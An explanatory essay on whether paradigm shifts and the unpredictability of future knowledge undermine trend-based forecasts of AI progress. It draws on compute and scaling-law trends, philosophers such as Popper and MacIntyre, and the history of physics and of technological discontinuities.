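# Paradigm shifts and unpredictable effects as objections to extrapolating AI progress

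## What is being extrapolated, and what the objection says

Trend extrapolation is forecasting by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. Researchers use it, alongside expert surveys and prediction markets, to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will match or exceed human abilities. The usual target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a system that does as well as a person across most intellectual work. Some critics of these forecasts argue that nobody could have reached relativity or quantum theory by plotting the progress of Newtonian physics, or predicted human language from a graph of earlier animal abilities. If machine intelligence depends on a comparable change, a curve through the last ten or fifteen years may give little idea of the next thirty.

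People who raise this objection mean different things by it, and it applies more to some parts of a forecast than to others.

### How a trend is built and extended

A forecaster picks a quantity with repeated measurements, such as the number of arithmetic operations used to train the largest AI models, and plots each value against its date. Many quantities in computing grow by a roughly constant factor each year, so the forecaster usually chooses a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies the value by ten. Growth by a constant factor appears as a straight line on this scale, and the slope gives the annual factor. To make the forecast, the forecaster extends the line past the last data point.

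According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the think tank RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), two research organisations, Epoch AI and METR, do much of the measuring of AI progress. Training compute (the total computation used to train a model) has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010 for leading systems. METR tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, here 50 percent. Task length is measured in human working time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace towards the end.

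Extending that line means counting doublings. A system with a one-hour horizon needs a little over five doublings to reach a forty-hour working week, which takes about three years at seven months each. This calculation doesn't require a theory of how AI works, but it does assume that whatever produced the doublings so far will keep producing them. Sarma and colleagues see this assumption as the method's weakness, because a method that "assumes continuity" cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

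### From inputs to capabilities

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report largely from Google DeepMind, makes a more ambitious calculation. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. The report extrapolates effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Effective compute has three sources of growth.

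| Source of growth | Factor per year | Length of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware: more computation per dollar | 1.5 | six decades |
| Investment: more dollars spent on hardware | 2.5 | about a decade |
| Algorithms: less computation for the same result | 3 | about a decade |

The three factors multiply. Spending 2.5 times as much on hardware that delivers 1.5 times as much per dollar buys 3.75 times the raw computing power, which is close to the fourfold annual growth the same report gives for the largest training runs. Algorithms that need a third of the computation for the same result triple the effective compute, so the total is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. Ten years of tenfold annual growth gives 10<sup>10</sup>, or ten billion, times today's effective compute.

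Researchers estimate the algorithmic factor, the least familiar of the three, by tracking how much computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance from year to year. One example is the accuracy that AlexNet, an image-recognition network, achieved in 2012 on ImageNet, a large image-classification test. The computation needed to match it has since fallen by a factor of about three each year, mostly through many small improvements and less through breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

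Compounding makes the ten-year figure very sensitive to the annual ones. A more recent estimate in the same report puts algorithmic gains at about sixfold a year instead of threefold. Doubling one annual factor multiplies the ten-year result by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. Annual figures that are too high compound in the same way. Genewein and colleagues also work out a version without the investment factor, for readers who doubt that investors will keep raising their spending. Better hardware and algorithms alone would still cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs a billion dollars in computation today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years.

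All of this is a forecast of inputs. With ten billion times the effective compute, developers could run about ten billion copies of a present-day system for each one they run now. They could also train a far larger system, but the forecast doesn't show what that system would be able to do. Predicting that also requires knowing how inputs translate into capabilities, a question Genewein and colleagues call "hard to answer".

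The best evidence for the step comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A typical one relates computation *C* to pretraining loss *L*, a measure of how badly a base model predicts unseen text, by a power law:

*L* ≈ *a* · *C*<sup>−*b*</sup>

Here *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in *C* reduces the loss by the same proportion, multiplying it by 10<sup>−*b*</sup>, whatever the starting point. The relationship has held over several orders of magnitude, although simple versions of it fail in some cases. But loss does not directly measure the ability to do a job, and Sarma and colleagues point out that it is unclear how loss, or a score on a standard test, relates to general intelligence.

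The gap matters because the same forecast of inputs is compatible with very different futures. Suppose each equal step up in capability takes ten times more effective compute than the last. Tenfold annual growth in effective compute then produces one step a year, indefinitely, and progress looks steady and rather slow. If capability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think the actual relationship could be either of these or anything in between. Among the signals that forecasters use, Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of compute trends as high, scaling laws as medium, and specific predicted years as low.

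### Paradigms in science and in technology

The word "paradigm" owes its present use to Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn used it for landmark pieces of work, accepted throughout a field, from which researchers learn for some years what a good problem and a good answer look like. Most research takes place within a paradigm. Kuhn called this normal science, and it accumulates because scientists choose problems they can expect to solve with concepts and instruments close to those they already have. Occasionally, some results persistently fail to fit the paradigm. The field may then enter a crisis, and an incompatible new paradigm replaces all or part of the old one. This replacement is a scientific revolution, or paradigm shift.

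According to Kuhn, scientists may know that their field is in crisis, and the pattern of the anomalies sometimes hints at what will resolve it. More often, the new paradigm comes to one person "all at once, sometimes in the middle of the night", by a process that Kuhn suspected might always be inscrutable. He also observed that a revolution may affect only some groups of scientists. X-rays upset physicists who worked on cathode rays, but astronomers could simply add them to the list of known radiations.

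Kuhn was writing about theories, and he admits in his preface that he said almost nothing about technological advance. The economist Giovanni Dosi applied the idea to engineering in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). Cimoli and Dosi later described three parts of a technological paradigm in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* (1995). A paradigm includes a body of problem-solving knowledge, some of it tacit, and a shared sense among practitioners of how to do things and improve them. It usually also includes a basic model of the product, which engineers refine over time. For example, they can track an aeroplane's speed, range and take-off weight from one design to the next.

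As engineers work through the possibilities of one paradigm, those measurements tend to follow a regular path, which Dosi calls a technological trajectory. *Technology and the Economy* (Dosi, Orsenigo and Sylos Labini, 2002) gives Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as the most famous example. Cimoli and Dosi expect such regularities to persist through changes in prices and market conditions, but to break when the underlying knowledge changes radically. On this view, a forecaster has good grounds for extending a trend while the paradigm lasts, but much weaker grounds for extending it beyond that.

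The difference between a shift of theory and a shift of technology matters for forecasting. A new theory replaces one set of beliefs about the world with another. Physics had no agreed scale for scoring Newton's theory against Einstein's, so there was no trend to extrapolate. A new technology often does an old job by new means, so the old measurements still apply. Airlines could compare a jet with a propeller aircraft on speed, range and cost per passenger even though the engines had little in common. The trend in such measurements may jump, change slope or continue much as before.

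In AI, a paradigm is the dominant way of building systems. Developers now train a large transformer to predict human-made text and other data, refine it with further training, often by rewarding successful answers, and then freeze it for use. Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of this approach, such as longer memory or the ability to keep learning after release, from paradigm shifts, such as a wholly new architecture or training procedure. They consider paradigm shifts "near impossible" to predict.

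What counts as a paradigm shift is partly a matter of taste, so people can agree on the facts about the last few years of AI and still disagree about whether one has just happened. Since 2024, developers have made large gains by letting models use more computation to reason before they answer. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) calls this a paradigm shift, while Genewein and colleagues list it among the features of the current paradigm.

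### The objection as an argument

Set out in steps, the objection runs like this:

1. Some past transformations could not have been foreseen by extending the trends that preceded them.
2. Advanced machine intelligence will depend on a transformation of this kind, or will be one.
3. So long-range extrapolation of machine intelligence is unreliable.

The first premise is a historical claim, and its two standard examples involve different kinds of change. The revolutions in physics changed people's beliefs, while the emergence of language gave a species new abilities.

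The second premise combines two claims that people can hold separately. The first is that AI developers still lack some discovery that no amount of scaling can replace. The second is that the arrival of advanced AI would itself be a break, as the arrival of language was, after which earlier measurements would no longer describe what was happening. Someone could believe that present methods are enough to produce advanced AI and still expect such a break when it arrives.

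*AI and the doomsday scenario*, a sceptical Substack essay, restates the physics example in machine learning terms: "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?" A gradient here shows which small adjustments would reduce a system's error, and training consists of making a huge number of these adjustments. The essay argues that AI systems improve in this way towards objectives that people have given them, whereas the great discoveries changed the concepts and the objectives. Its immediate target is the idea that superintelligent machines will do science at an ever-faster pace, so its doubts concern what the machines could achieve as well as what forecasters could know.

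The conclusion is about long-range forecasts, so someone who accepts the argument can still trust a trend line for next year. Erdil thinks extrapolation is badly misleading in the long run, but puts the limit at "a few years" and grants that it often works better than other methods for tasks that AI can already do tolerably well.

### What might be unpredictable

"Unreliable" can apply to at least four features of a forecast.

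The most obvious thing being extrapolated is the **date**. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers' median estimate of the year by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. Such a date could come sooner if researchers make an unforeseen discovery, or later if they fail to make a necessary one.

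A forecaster might be roughly right about when AI will reach a threshold but quite wrong about the **rate** of progress before and after it. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, would increase the growth factor, which a straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes is constant.

The objection can also concern the **level** at which progress stops. Many processes follow an S-curve, or sigmoid, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up, and flattens at a ceiling. The slogan "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" makes this point against AI forecasts. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the slogan as tiresome but technically true. Knowing that a curve must flatten is not enough to predict the level at which it will.

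The last category is **effects**. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. They note that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. A capability curve could be accurate to the month without showing how people would use the systems or be affected by them.

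### Used to argue for later, and for sooner

The objection is more familiar as an argument that advanced AI is far off. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* summarizes the popular argument that large language models can never become AGI, that AGI needs a new paradigm, and that it is therefore too distant to worry about. The post disputes the last step. It names the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus among those who think the field went wrong with language models.

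Some people who expect a new paradigm draw a less relaxed conclusion. Among those Sarma and colleagues call "paradigm shift advocates", some think a few targeted innovations will be enough and expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s. Others expect more radical departures and place AGI in the 2050s or later. LeCun has estimated several years, if not a decade, and has said it could take much longer.

Erdil uses the objection to argue that people who reason from what AI does now will underestimate the coming decade, which he expects to bring many more sudden gains and new abilities. He reproduces a table that the computer scientist Andrew Ng published in 2016 to show what AI could do at the time. It doesn't include question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, the abilities that stood out by 2025. A forecaster who imagined only better and cheaper versions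 of the abilities in the table would have missed nearly everything that mattered. Erdil also recalls that the economist Robin Hanson, in 2012, asked AI experts how far their field had come in twenty years and extrapolated from their answers that human-level AI was a century or more away. Doubts about extrapolation were, in that case, a reason to expect it sooner.

Erdil criticises forecasts that extend a list of present abilities, or experts' impressions of past progress, which is a looser method than projecting growth in effective compute. Still, he and the sceptics both start from the claim that the future of AI may not resemble a continuation of its past. To conclude that developments will come later than extrapolation suggests, a sceptic must also assume that some necessary discovery is missing and will be slow to arrive. Erdil's conclusion that they will come sooner, or be stranger,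 requires assuming that discoveries are frequent and mostly bring new abilities. Someone who accepts the objection but neither assumption should widen their range of dates at both ends.

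## The argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Philosophers made a general version of this objection long before anyone used trends in training compute to forecast AI progress. Progress in science and technology consists largely of learning things that nobody knew before. A forecaster who could state today what people will discover in 2040 would already know it, so the discovery would have been made before 2040. If this argument is right, long-range forecasts face a logical problem that better data won't solve.

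Forecasts of AI progress, however, give a date, a rate of growth or a total, and seldom describe what researchers will discover. These figures may be predictable even when the discoveries are not.

### Popper's case against historical prophecy

The philosopher of science Karl Popper made the argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). "Historicism" was his name for the belief that history follows laws or patterns from which one can foretell its course, and Marx was his main example. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, takes five steps from the book's preface:

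1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism fails.

McDonough illustrates the reasoning with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population trends and finite resources. Malthus could not have accounted for what people later learned about growing food, managing land and limiting births. His prediction is the kind of failed trend extrapolation that critics of AI forecasts have in mind.

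The argument depends on the claim that future scientific knowledge cannot be predicted. Popper found this claim convincing in itself, because "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow", but he admitted that this was not a proof and said he had a formal one elsewhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results.

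Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper has made the claim true by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later and don't know now, then nobody has it now. The article compares this to a professor who warns a class that they can't know the right answers to questions they don't know the right answers to. The warning is correct, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article says we should expect plenty of unforeseen discoveries, but it bases this on how many there have been in the past, not on logic. People can also know something about a discovery before anyone makes it, as some did in the early 1900s when they predicted television without understanding how to build a set.

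Popper thought some forecasting was possible. He pointed out that most predictions in natural science are conditional, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". Astronomers can predict an eclipse outright only because the solar system is, in his words, "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", and human society is none of these. He also distinguished laws, which hold universally, from trends, which are facts about one stretch of history and can stop or reverse when the conditions behind them change.

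An AI forecast usually combines conditional predictions with trends. A scaling law has Popper's conditional form because it predicts roughly what loss a model will reach if a developer trains it with a given amount of computation. The growth of training compute is a trend, even if it looks like a straight line on a chart, and so is Moore's law, despite its name. Anyone who wants to forecast a date has to combine the scaling law with the trend, so the date can't be more reliable than the trend.

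### Inventing the wheel

Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example he credits to Popper. Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes, with difficulty, a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict a discovery that consists of working out a radically new concept, because stating the prediction requires already having the concept.

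MacIntyre uses the word "radically" to meet the obvious objection that people imagined flying machines long before anyone built one. He answers that anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can put the two together, so the idea was new but not radically new. He adds that Jules Verne merely foretold submarines, whereas MacIntyre's argument concerns predictions with rational grounds.

Artificial general intelligence looks more like the flying machine than the wheel. People already know what machines and human intellectual work are, and the idea of a machine that does this work combines the two. MacIntyre saw no reason why people should not one day build computers that simulate wide ranges of human behaviour, pursue goals and make decisions. His argument does apply to how such a machine might be built. If AI developers still lack some radically new concept, nobody can now say what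 it is. One of MacIntyre's examples is that nobody could have rationally predicted Alan Turing's proof of the 1930s theorem that underlies much of computing, or the later work that depended on it.

The Stone Age prediction runs into trouble because the forecaster invents the wheel by describing it. He could have predicted that someone would find a much easier way to move heavy loads within ten years without having any idea of a wheel. Whether he had good reason to believe this would depend on other things, such as whether people had been finding easier ways to move loads for several generations. The wheel argument doesn't apply to a forecast like this, which gives a date and a level of performance but doesn't specify the method.

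### Deutsch on prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch, a self-described follower of Popper, uses the argument to test forecasts. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Joe Walker, he imagines someone in 1900 trying to predict the future of energy. Scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could produce power, so the forecast would have left out nuclear energy. Deutsch then supposes that the forecaster learns by magic that nuclear power is coming. The forecaster might conclude that the world will burn much less fossil fuel and that carbon dioxide will not build up in the atmosphere. That would also be wrong, because the forecaster would not know about the later environmental movement that, as Deutsch puts it, stigmatised nuclear energy. So a forecaster with perfect information about a technology can still be wrong about its effects.

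For Deutsch, a legitimate prediction follows from a good explanation, one that is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts and whose rivals have failed under criticism. He calls any other claim about the future prophecy. Astronomers can predict the orbit of Mars because they understand it and because people would have to change their circumstances enormously before they could move a planet. By contrast, he considers "Humans are going to solve this problem within X years" a prophecy. In his own writing about ageing, he allows himself to say that no known law of physics or biology limits the human lifespan, but not that people will remove the limit by a certain date. He also refuses to estimate the chance of a global catastrophe from base rates, although he accepts a probability calculated from an explanation, as with collisions from the asteroid belt.

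On this test, "AGI by 2035" and "no AGI before 2060" are both prophecy, because both put a date on a discovery that has not yet been made. Sceptics who say the missing discovery is decades away tend to overlook that the test also applies to them.

But Deutsch seems to apply the test less strictly than he states it. In the same interview he praises a book that predicted the Soviet Union would collapse around 1984. Its author was "only five years out", he says, and had given explanatory arguments for why the system could not survive. When and how it collapsed presumably depended on ideas and decisions that nobody had yet come up with. If an explanation can support a rough date there, it can do so elsewhere. Extending a trend is therefore defensible when the forecaster can explain why it has lasted and why its causes will continue. The growth in training compute has a partial explanation of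 this sort. Larger models have done better, so investors have paid for larger models. On this explanation, the trend could end if, for example, a few very expensive models disappointed their buyers.

### Predicting a mind greater than one's own

The writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued in a 1993 paper that human models of the future would stop working once intelligence greater than ours existed. He thought science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first. They could once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now found "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge still used a trend to predict when greater-than-human intelligence would arrive, though not what would follow. Relying mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, he wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

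*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof of a related claim, that even someone who knows a superintelligent system's final goals cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions it will take. The proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

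The proof rules out only a person who can predict every decision on every subject. Predicting some decisions takes much less intelligence. A beginner at chess, for example, can often see that a grandmaster is about to recapture a queen. Running an identical copy of a computer program on the same inputs predicts its decisions with no intelligence at all. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can still do better than chance, so the proof limits only detailed prediction.

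The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a more useful distinction, known as Vingean uncertainty. An observer facing a sufficiently intelligent system becomes less confident about what it will do and more confident about the outcome. IBM's engineers did not know which move their chess computer Deep Blue would make on each turn, but they knew it would try to win. A weak player facing such a machine might give each of its thirty legal moves about a 3 percent chance and still be 99 percent sure of losing. A random number generator is also unpredictable, but its output isn't directed at any outcome.

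Outcomes are easier to predict in chess than outside games, because the rules define winning and everyone knows the program is trying to win. Yampolskiy points out that outside games, people may know a system's goal only vaguely ("make the world better"), and most ways of reaching a desirable result have bad side effects. An observer who is sure that a system will reach its goal may therefore know very little about what else will happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied to Vinge that people might list the values that the creators of a superintelligence are likely to have, then work out what kind of world each set of values would lead to. This works only if the creators manage to pass their values on to the system. The physicist Michael Nielsen replied more modestly that we can still rule out some futures, for instance because they would break the laws of physics.

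These arguments all concern the behaviour of a system that already exists. They give reason to doubt detailed accounts of life after superintelligence, but they have no bearing on how quickly anyone will build it.

### Programs with no shortcut

Computer science places some limits on prediction that hold for any predictor, however clever. According to Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, the only way to find out what state some programs will be in after a million steps is to carry out all million steps. Rice's theorem establishes that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever show a given non-trivial behaviour.

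These limits matter for AI because developers cannot simply calculate how capable a new design will be. Genewein and colleagues use a theoretical ideal as an upper bound, an agent called AIXI that does as well as possible on average across all computable tasks. AIXI is impossible to compute, so any real system can only approximate it, and developers may learn how good a particular approximation is only by building and running it. Forecasters therefore have to work from the results of existing systems, and Genewein and colleagues warn that superintelligence could turn out very different from anything extrapolated from them.

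MacIntyre used a related result, proved by Alonzo Church, to argue that the future of mathematics is unpredictable. He imagined a program that picks out some formulas, currently neither proved nor disproved, that mathematicians will prove within ten years. He argued that the program would need a procedure for recognising provable formulas, and Church had shown that no such procedure exists for any system rich enough to express arithmetic. But Church's result concerns a procedure that gives the right answer for every formula, so it doesn't prevent a program or a mathematician from being right about some of them. MacIntyre acknowledged that this premise was logically controversial, and said he was not offering a proof that unpredictability could never be overcome.

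A system's large-scale behaviour can sometimes be predicted even when there is no shortcut for predicting its details. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that repeatedly update according to simple rules. They grouped cells into blocks and looked for simpler rules that would reproduce the blocks' behaviour. For some automata whose fine detail has no shortcut, they found that the large-scale pattern was still predictable. Engineers likewise predict the pressure and temperature of gases every day, although nobody can follow each molecule. In roughly the same way, a scaling law can give a good estimate of an AI model's average prediction error before training begins, though no one could say which sentences the model will get wrong.

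### Totals without their contents

The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose that researchers find small improvements to AI algorithms independently of one another, at a steady average rate of *λ* per year. The number they find in *T* years follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution:

expected number = *λT*, standard deviation = √(*λT*)

If there are on average twenty improvements a year, the expected number over five years is 100 and the standard deviation is 10, so the count will fall between 90 and 110 about two times in three. The forecaster doesn't need to know what any of the improvements will be. The relative error shrinks over longer periods because the standard deviation grows only as the square root of the expected number.

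Suppose that everything depends on one breakthrough, and that breakthroughs of this kind arrive once every ten years on average. The waiting time then follows an exponential distribution, with a 5 percent chance of being less than about six months and a 5 percent chance of being more than thirty years. Even if we knew the average rate exactly, which nobody does, the date would still be very uncertain.

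How predictable the date of advanced AI is depends on how many separate discoveries it requires. If many small gains are enough, their individual unpredictability largely averages out, and a forecaster can reasonably hope to get the rate, the total and even the approximate date right. If one idea is missing, its date is nearly as hard to predict as its content. The record so far looks more like the first case, since the steady fall in the computation needed to match AlexNet came mostly from small improvements. But that evidence comes from image recognition and similar tasks, and someone who thinks AI lacks a crucial concept will say that small improvements were never going to supply it.

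MacIntyre would have accepted much of this. He lists statistical regularities among the things that make social life predictable, and one of his examples is that putting more qualified scientists to work on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely. He also thought that historians could sometimes explain why discoveries cluster in certain periods. He cites work by Smyth and Ash, who found that naive methods, such as assuming that the economy would grow at its average rate for the past ten years, did better than sophisticated forecasts for the OECD. MacIntyre meant this as a criticism of economic theory, but it also supports simple extrapolation, at least over short periods.

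### When the conditions change

The replies no longer work when *λ* changes. Counting discoveries without knowing their contents works only while whatever produces them stays roughly the same, and a forecaster cannot tell from the count alone when that is about to change. MacIntyre observed that people can know statistical regularities more or less independently of knowing their causes. A forecaster can therefore extend a trend easily while having little idea of what would break it.

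Popper's main complaint about historicists was that they could not imagine "a change in the conditions of change". In a passage that appears in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, he says that trends are real but persist only as long as certain initial conditions do. Marx, for example, had described a trend towards accumulating means of production, such as factories and machines. Popper thought this trend would hardly continue if the population shrank rapidly, which might happen for reasons unrelated to economics. He advised continually trying to imagine conditions under which a trend would disappear.

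That advice is sensible but can't be complete, because nobody can list all the conditions. MacIntyre's example is a 1968 simulation of the Vietnam War by Jeffrey Milstein and William Mitchell, based on generalisations from a study of the Anglo-German naval race before 1914. The Tet offensive, a surprise communist attack that year, badly upset their predictions. They then considered how a later model might include the factors behind the attack. MacIntyre objected that such factors are easy to identify afterwards, but at the outset there is no definite list of them to put into a model.

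In AI, the rate of discovery depends on money, chips, the number of researchers and how hard the remaining problems are. Several of these depend on decisions that investors and governments haven't made yet, and MacIntyre counts unmade decisions as another source of unpredictability. The rate might fall because investors lose patience or because researchers use up the ideas that the current approach makes available. Small improvements would then all become scarce at once, and averaging would no longer make them predictable, because it assumes that they arrive independently. Recursive self-improvement might instead push the rate far above anything in the record.

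Genewein and colleagues describe a race in which AI adds to research output while each further advance takes more effort than the last. The long-run outcome depends on the difference between the two rates, which is hard to measure early on. Suppose AI adds 10 percent a year to research output. After twenty years, output will be about 50 percent higher than it is now if growing difficulty takes away 8 percent a year, but about a third lower if it takes away 12 percent. With only a few years of noisy data, researchers could easily fail to tell these two cases apart.

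## What the revolutions in physics did and did not make unpredictable

Relativity and quantum theory are the standard examples of knowledge that nobody could have extrapolated. In the 1890s physicists explained motion and gravity with Newton's laws, light with Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, and heat as the motion of molecules. They thought light waves travelled through the ether, a material medium that filled all space. Einstein's special relativity (1905) did without the ether and made measured lengths and times depend on the observer's motion. His general relativity (1915) replaced Newton's account of gravity. Quantum theory, developed between 1900 and the late 1920s, abandoned the idea that matter and light can exchange energy in amounts of any size.

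Nobody arrived at these theories by extrapolating a trend. But the objection is about forecasting what machines will be able to do, so the physics example supports it only if changes of theory also disrupted measured trends in technology, and only some of them did.

### What Michelson and Kelvin expected

In popular accounts, physicists around 1900 thought their subject was nearly finished. The usual evidence is a remark that future discoveries would lie in the sixth decimal place, which the American experimenter Albert Michelson made in *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, his 1894 address at the University of Chicago. Michelson attributed the remark to "an eminent physicist". He thought it probable that "most of the grand underlying principles" were now firmly established, but he also said it was "never safe to affirm" that physics had no greater marvels in store, which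 people tend to leave out.

Michelson was bolder in a 1903 book, where he called the chance that new discoveries would supplant the fundamental laws "exceedingly remote". But he mentioned decimal places to argue that exact measurement leads to discoveries. His examples included a planet that astronomers found through small irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and a gas in the atmosphere that Lord Rayleigh found because nitrogen samples did not weigh quite what they should have.

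Kelvin correctly predicted where new physics would come from, but not how much it would change. Montambaux (2026) recounts in *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud* that precise measurements in Berlin in 1900 showed that the accepted formula for the radiation from hot bodies failed at low frequencies. Max Planck found a formula that fitted the new data. Two months later he derived it, but only by assuming that energy is exchanged in amounts of a fixed size.

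Lord Kelvin is also famously cited, for supposedly dismissing two problems as small clouds on the horizon of physics. In *Nineteenth century clouds over the dynamical theory of heat and light*, Kelvin (1901) described two clouds but didn't call them small. The first was the question of how the Earth could move through the ether. An experiment by Michelson and Edward Morley seemed to show that the ether near the Earth's surface moved along with the planet, which conflicted with astronomical evidence. Kelvin could see no flaw in the experiment and concluded that this cloud was still "very dense".

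Kelvin's second cloud was a theorem that gives every independent way a molecule can move or vibrate an equal share of the heat energy. For a gas of two-atom molecules, the theorem predicted that warming the gas by one degree would take seven units of heat, but experiments found about five, as if the molecules were not vibrating at all. Kelvin suggested abandoning the theorem. He was right that it fails, but explaining why required quantum theory, which Einstein applied to the problem in 1907.

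Passon (*Kelvin's clouds*, 2021) checked thirteen references to Kelvin's lecture in textbooks and popular science books and found all of them inaccurate in some way. The claim that physics had nothing new to discover does not appear in any of Kelvin's writings. Passon thinks the legend survives partly because it makes the later changes look more sensational. Some physicists really were complacent. Planck's teacher Philipp von Jolly told him in the 1870s that physics was almost complete. But Maxwell had already rejected, in 1871, the view that physicists had only more decimal places left to measure.

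A well-informed physicist in 1900 could have named the two areas where existing theories had problems, but couldn't have predicted from that when or how the problems would be solved. Similarly, AI researchers may have an accurate list of what language models can't do, but they can't infer from it how long those problems will take to solve or whether solving them will require a new paradigm.

### How much of the old physics survived

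Physicists expect a new theory to give almost the same answers as the old one wherever the old one has passed its tests. This is the correspondence principle, and a number in Kelvin's lecture illustrates it. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz had suggested that objects shrink slightly in their direction of motion. Kelvin put the shrinkage of an apparatus travelling round the Sun with the Earth at one part in a hundred million. He got this by dividing the Earth's speed (30 kilometres a second) by the speed of light (300,000 kilometres a second) and squaring the result. Relativity's corrections to Newton's laws are about this size at such speeds, so engineers could still use those laws to design bridges after learning that they were wrong.

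The radiation formulas behave in the same way. The older theory gives one value for the energy at each frequency, and Planck's law multiplies it by a correction:

Planck's value ÷ classical value = *x* / (e<sup>*x*</sup> − 1), where *x* = *hν* / *kT*

Here *ν* is the frequency, *T* is the temperature, and *h* and *k* are constants of nature. At low frequencies *x* is small and the correction is close to 1. When *x* is 0.01, the classical value is half a percent too high. When *x* is 10, it is about 2,200 times the correct value. Tests of the classical formula only at low frequencies, however accurate, would not have shown how badly it fails at high ones.

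The formulas AI forecasters use have the same strength and weakness. Even if someone found a much better theory of intelligence, the measured relationship between computation and pretraining loss would still hold for the kinds of model on which researchers measured it. But the correspondence principle does not guarantee that the relationship will hold for systems a million times larger. It also does not guarantee that forecast dates will be right, because they also depend on trends in technology.

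### Three technological records

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measured several of those trends in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). The group deliberately focused on technologies likely to show sudden jumps, and measured the size of each discontinuity by how many years ahead of the earlier trend the advance arrived. Three of the cases involve modern physics, and their results were very different.

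**Particle accelerators** show the least disturbance, although physicists have rebuilt them on new principles several times. In the early 1930s John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton used a high voltage to drive protons at a target, while Ernest Lawrence's cyclotron sent them round a spiral path. Later designers turned to synchrotrons, which keep particles on a fixed ring, and then to machines that collide two beams head-on. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate in any of three measures. One of these was the Lorentz factor, a quantity from relativity that gives how much time slows for a moving particle. The paper used a single exponential curve for each measure over the whole record. A forecaster could have extended those curves through several changes of design without knowing what the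 new machines would look like. The paper tested only for sudden gains, so its results don't rule out periods of slow progress.

**Superconductors** are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. Physicists discovered the first in 1911, and by 1986 they had raised the record temperature from about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) to a little under 30. A theory published in 1957 explained superconductivity in terms of quantum physics and seemed to rule it out much above 30 kelvin. Then researchers found an unexpected family of ceramic superconductors. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives records of 35 kelvin in 1986 and 93 kelvin in 1987. At the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvin a year, that 58-kelvin rise would have taken about 141 years. It took one year, so AI Impacts counts it as a jump of 140 years.

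The rate of progress also changed, from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year, but the new rate did not last either. According to Sabine's Newsletter, the record at normal pressure stood at 133 kelvin from 1993 until researchers in Texas reached 151 kelvin in 2026. Adding 5.7 kelvin a year to the 1993 record would have predicted about 320 kelvin by 2026, well above room temperature.

The superconductor record also shows that progress in theory and progress in performance can come at different times. The 1957 theory won a Nobel Prize, but AI Impacts found no jump in performance around that date. The big jump came thirty years later, from materials that the theory had seemed to exclude, and it did not require replacing quantum mechanics. Forecasters could make similar mistakes about AI if they rely on a theoretical ceiling or a recent burst of progress.

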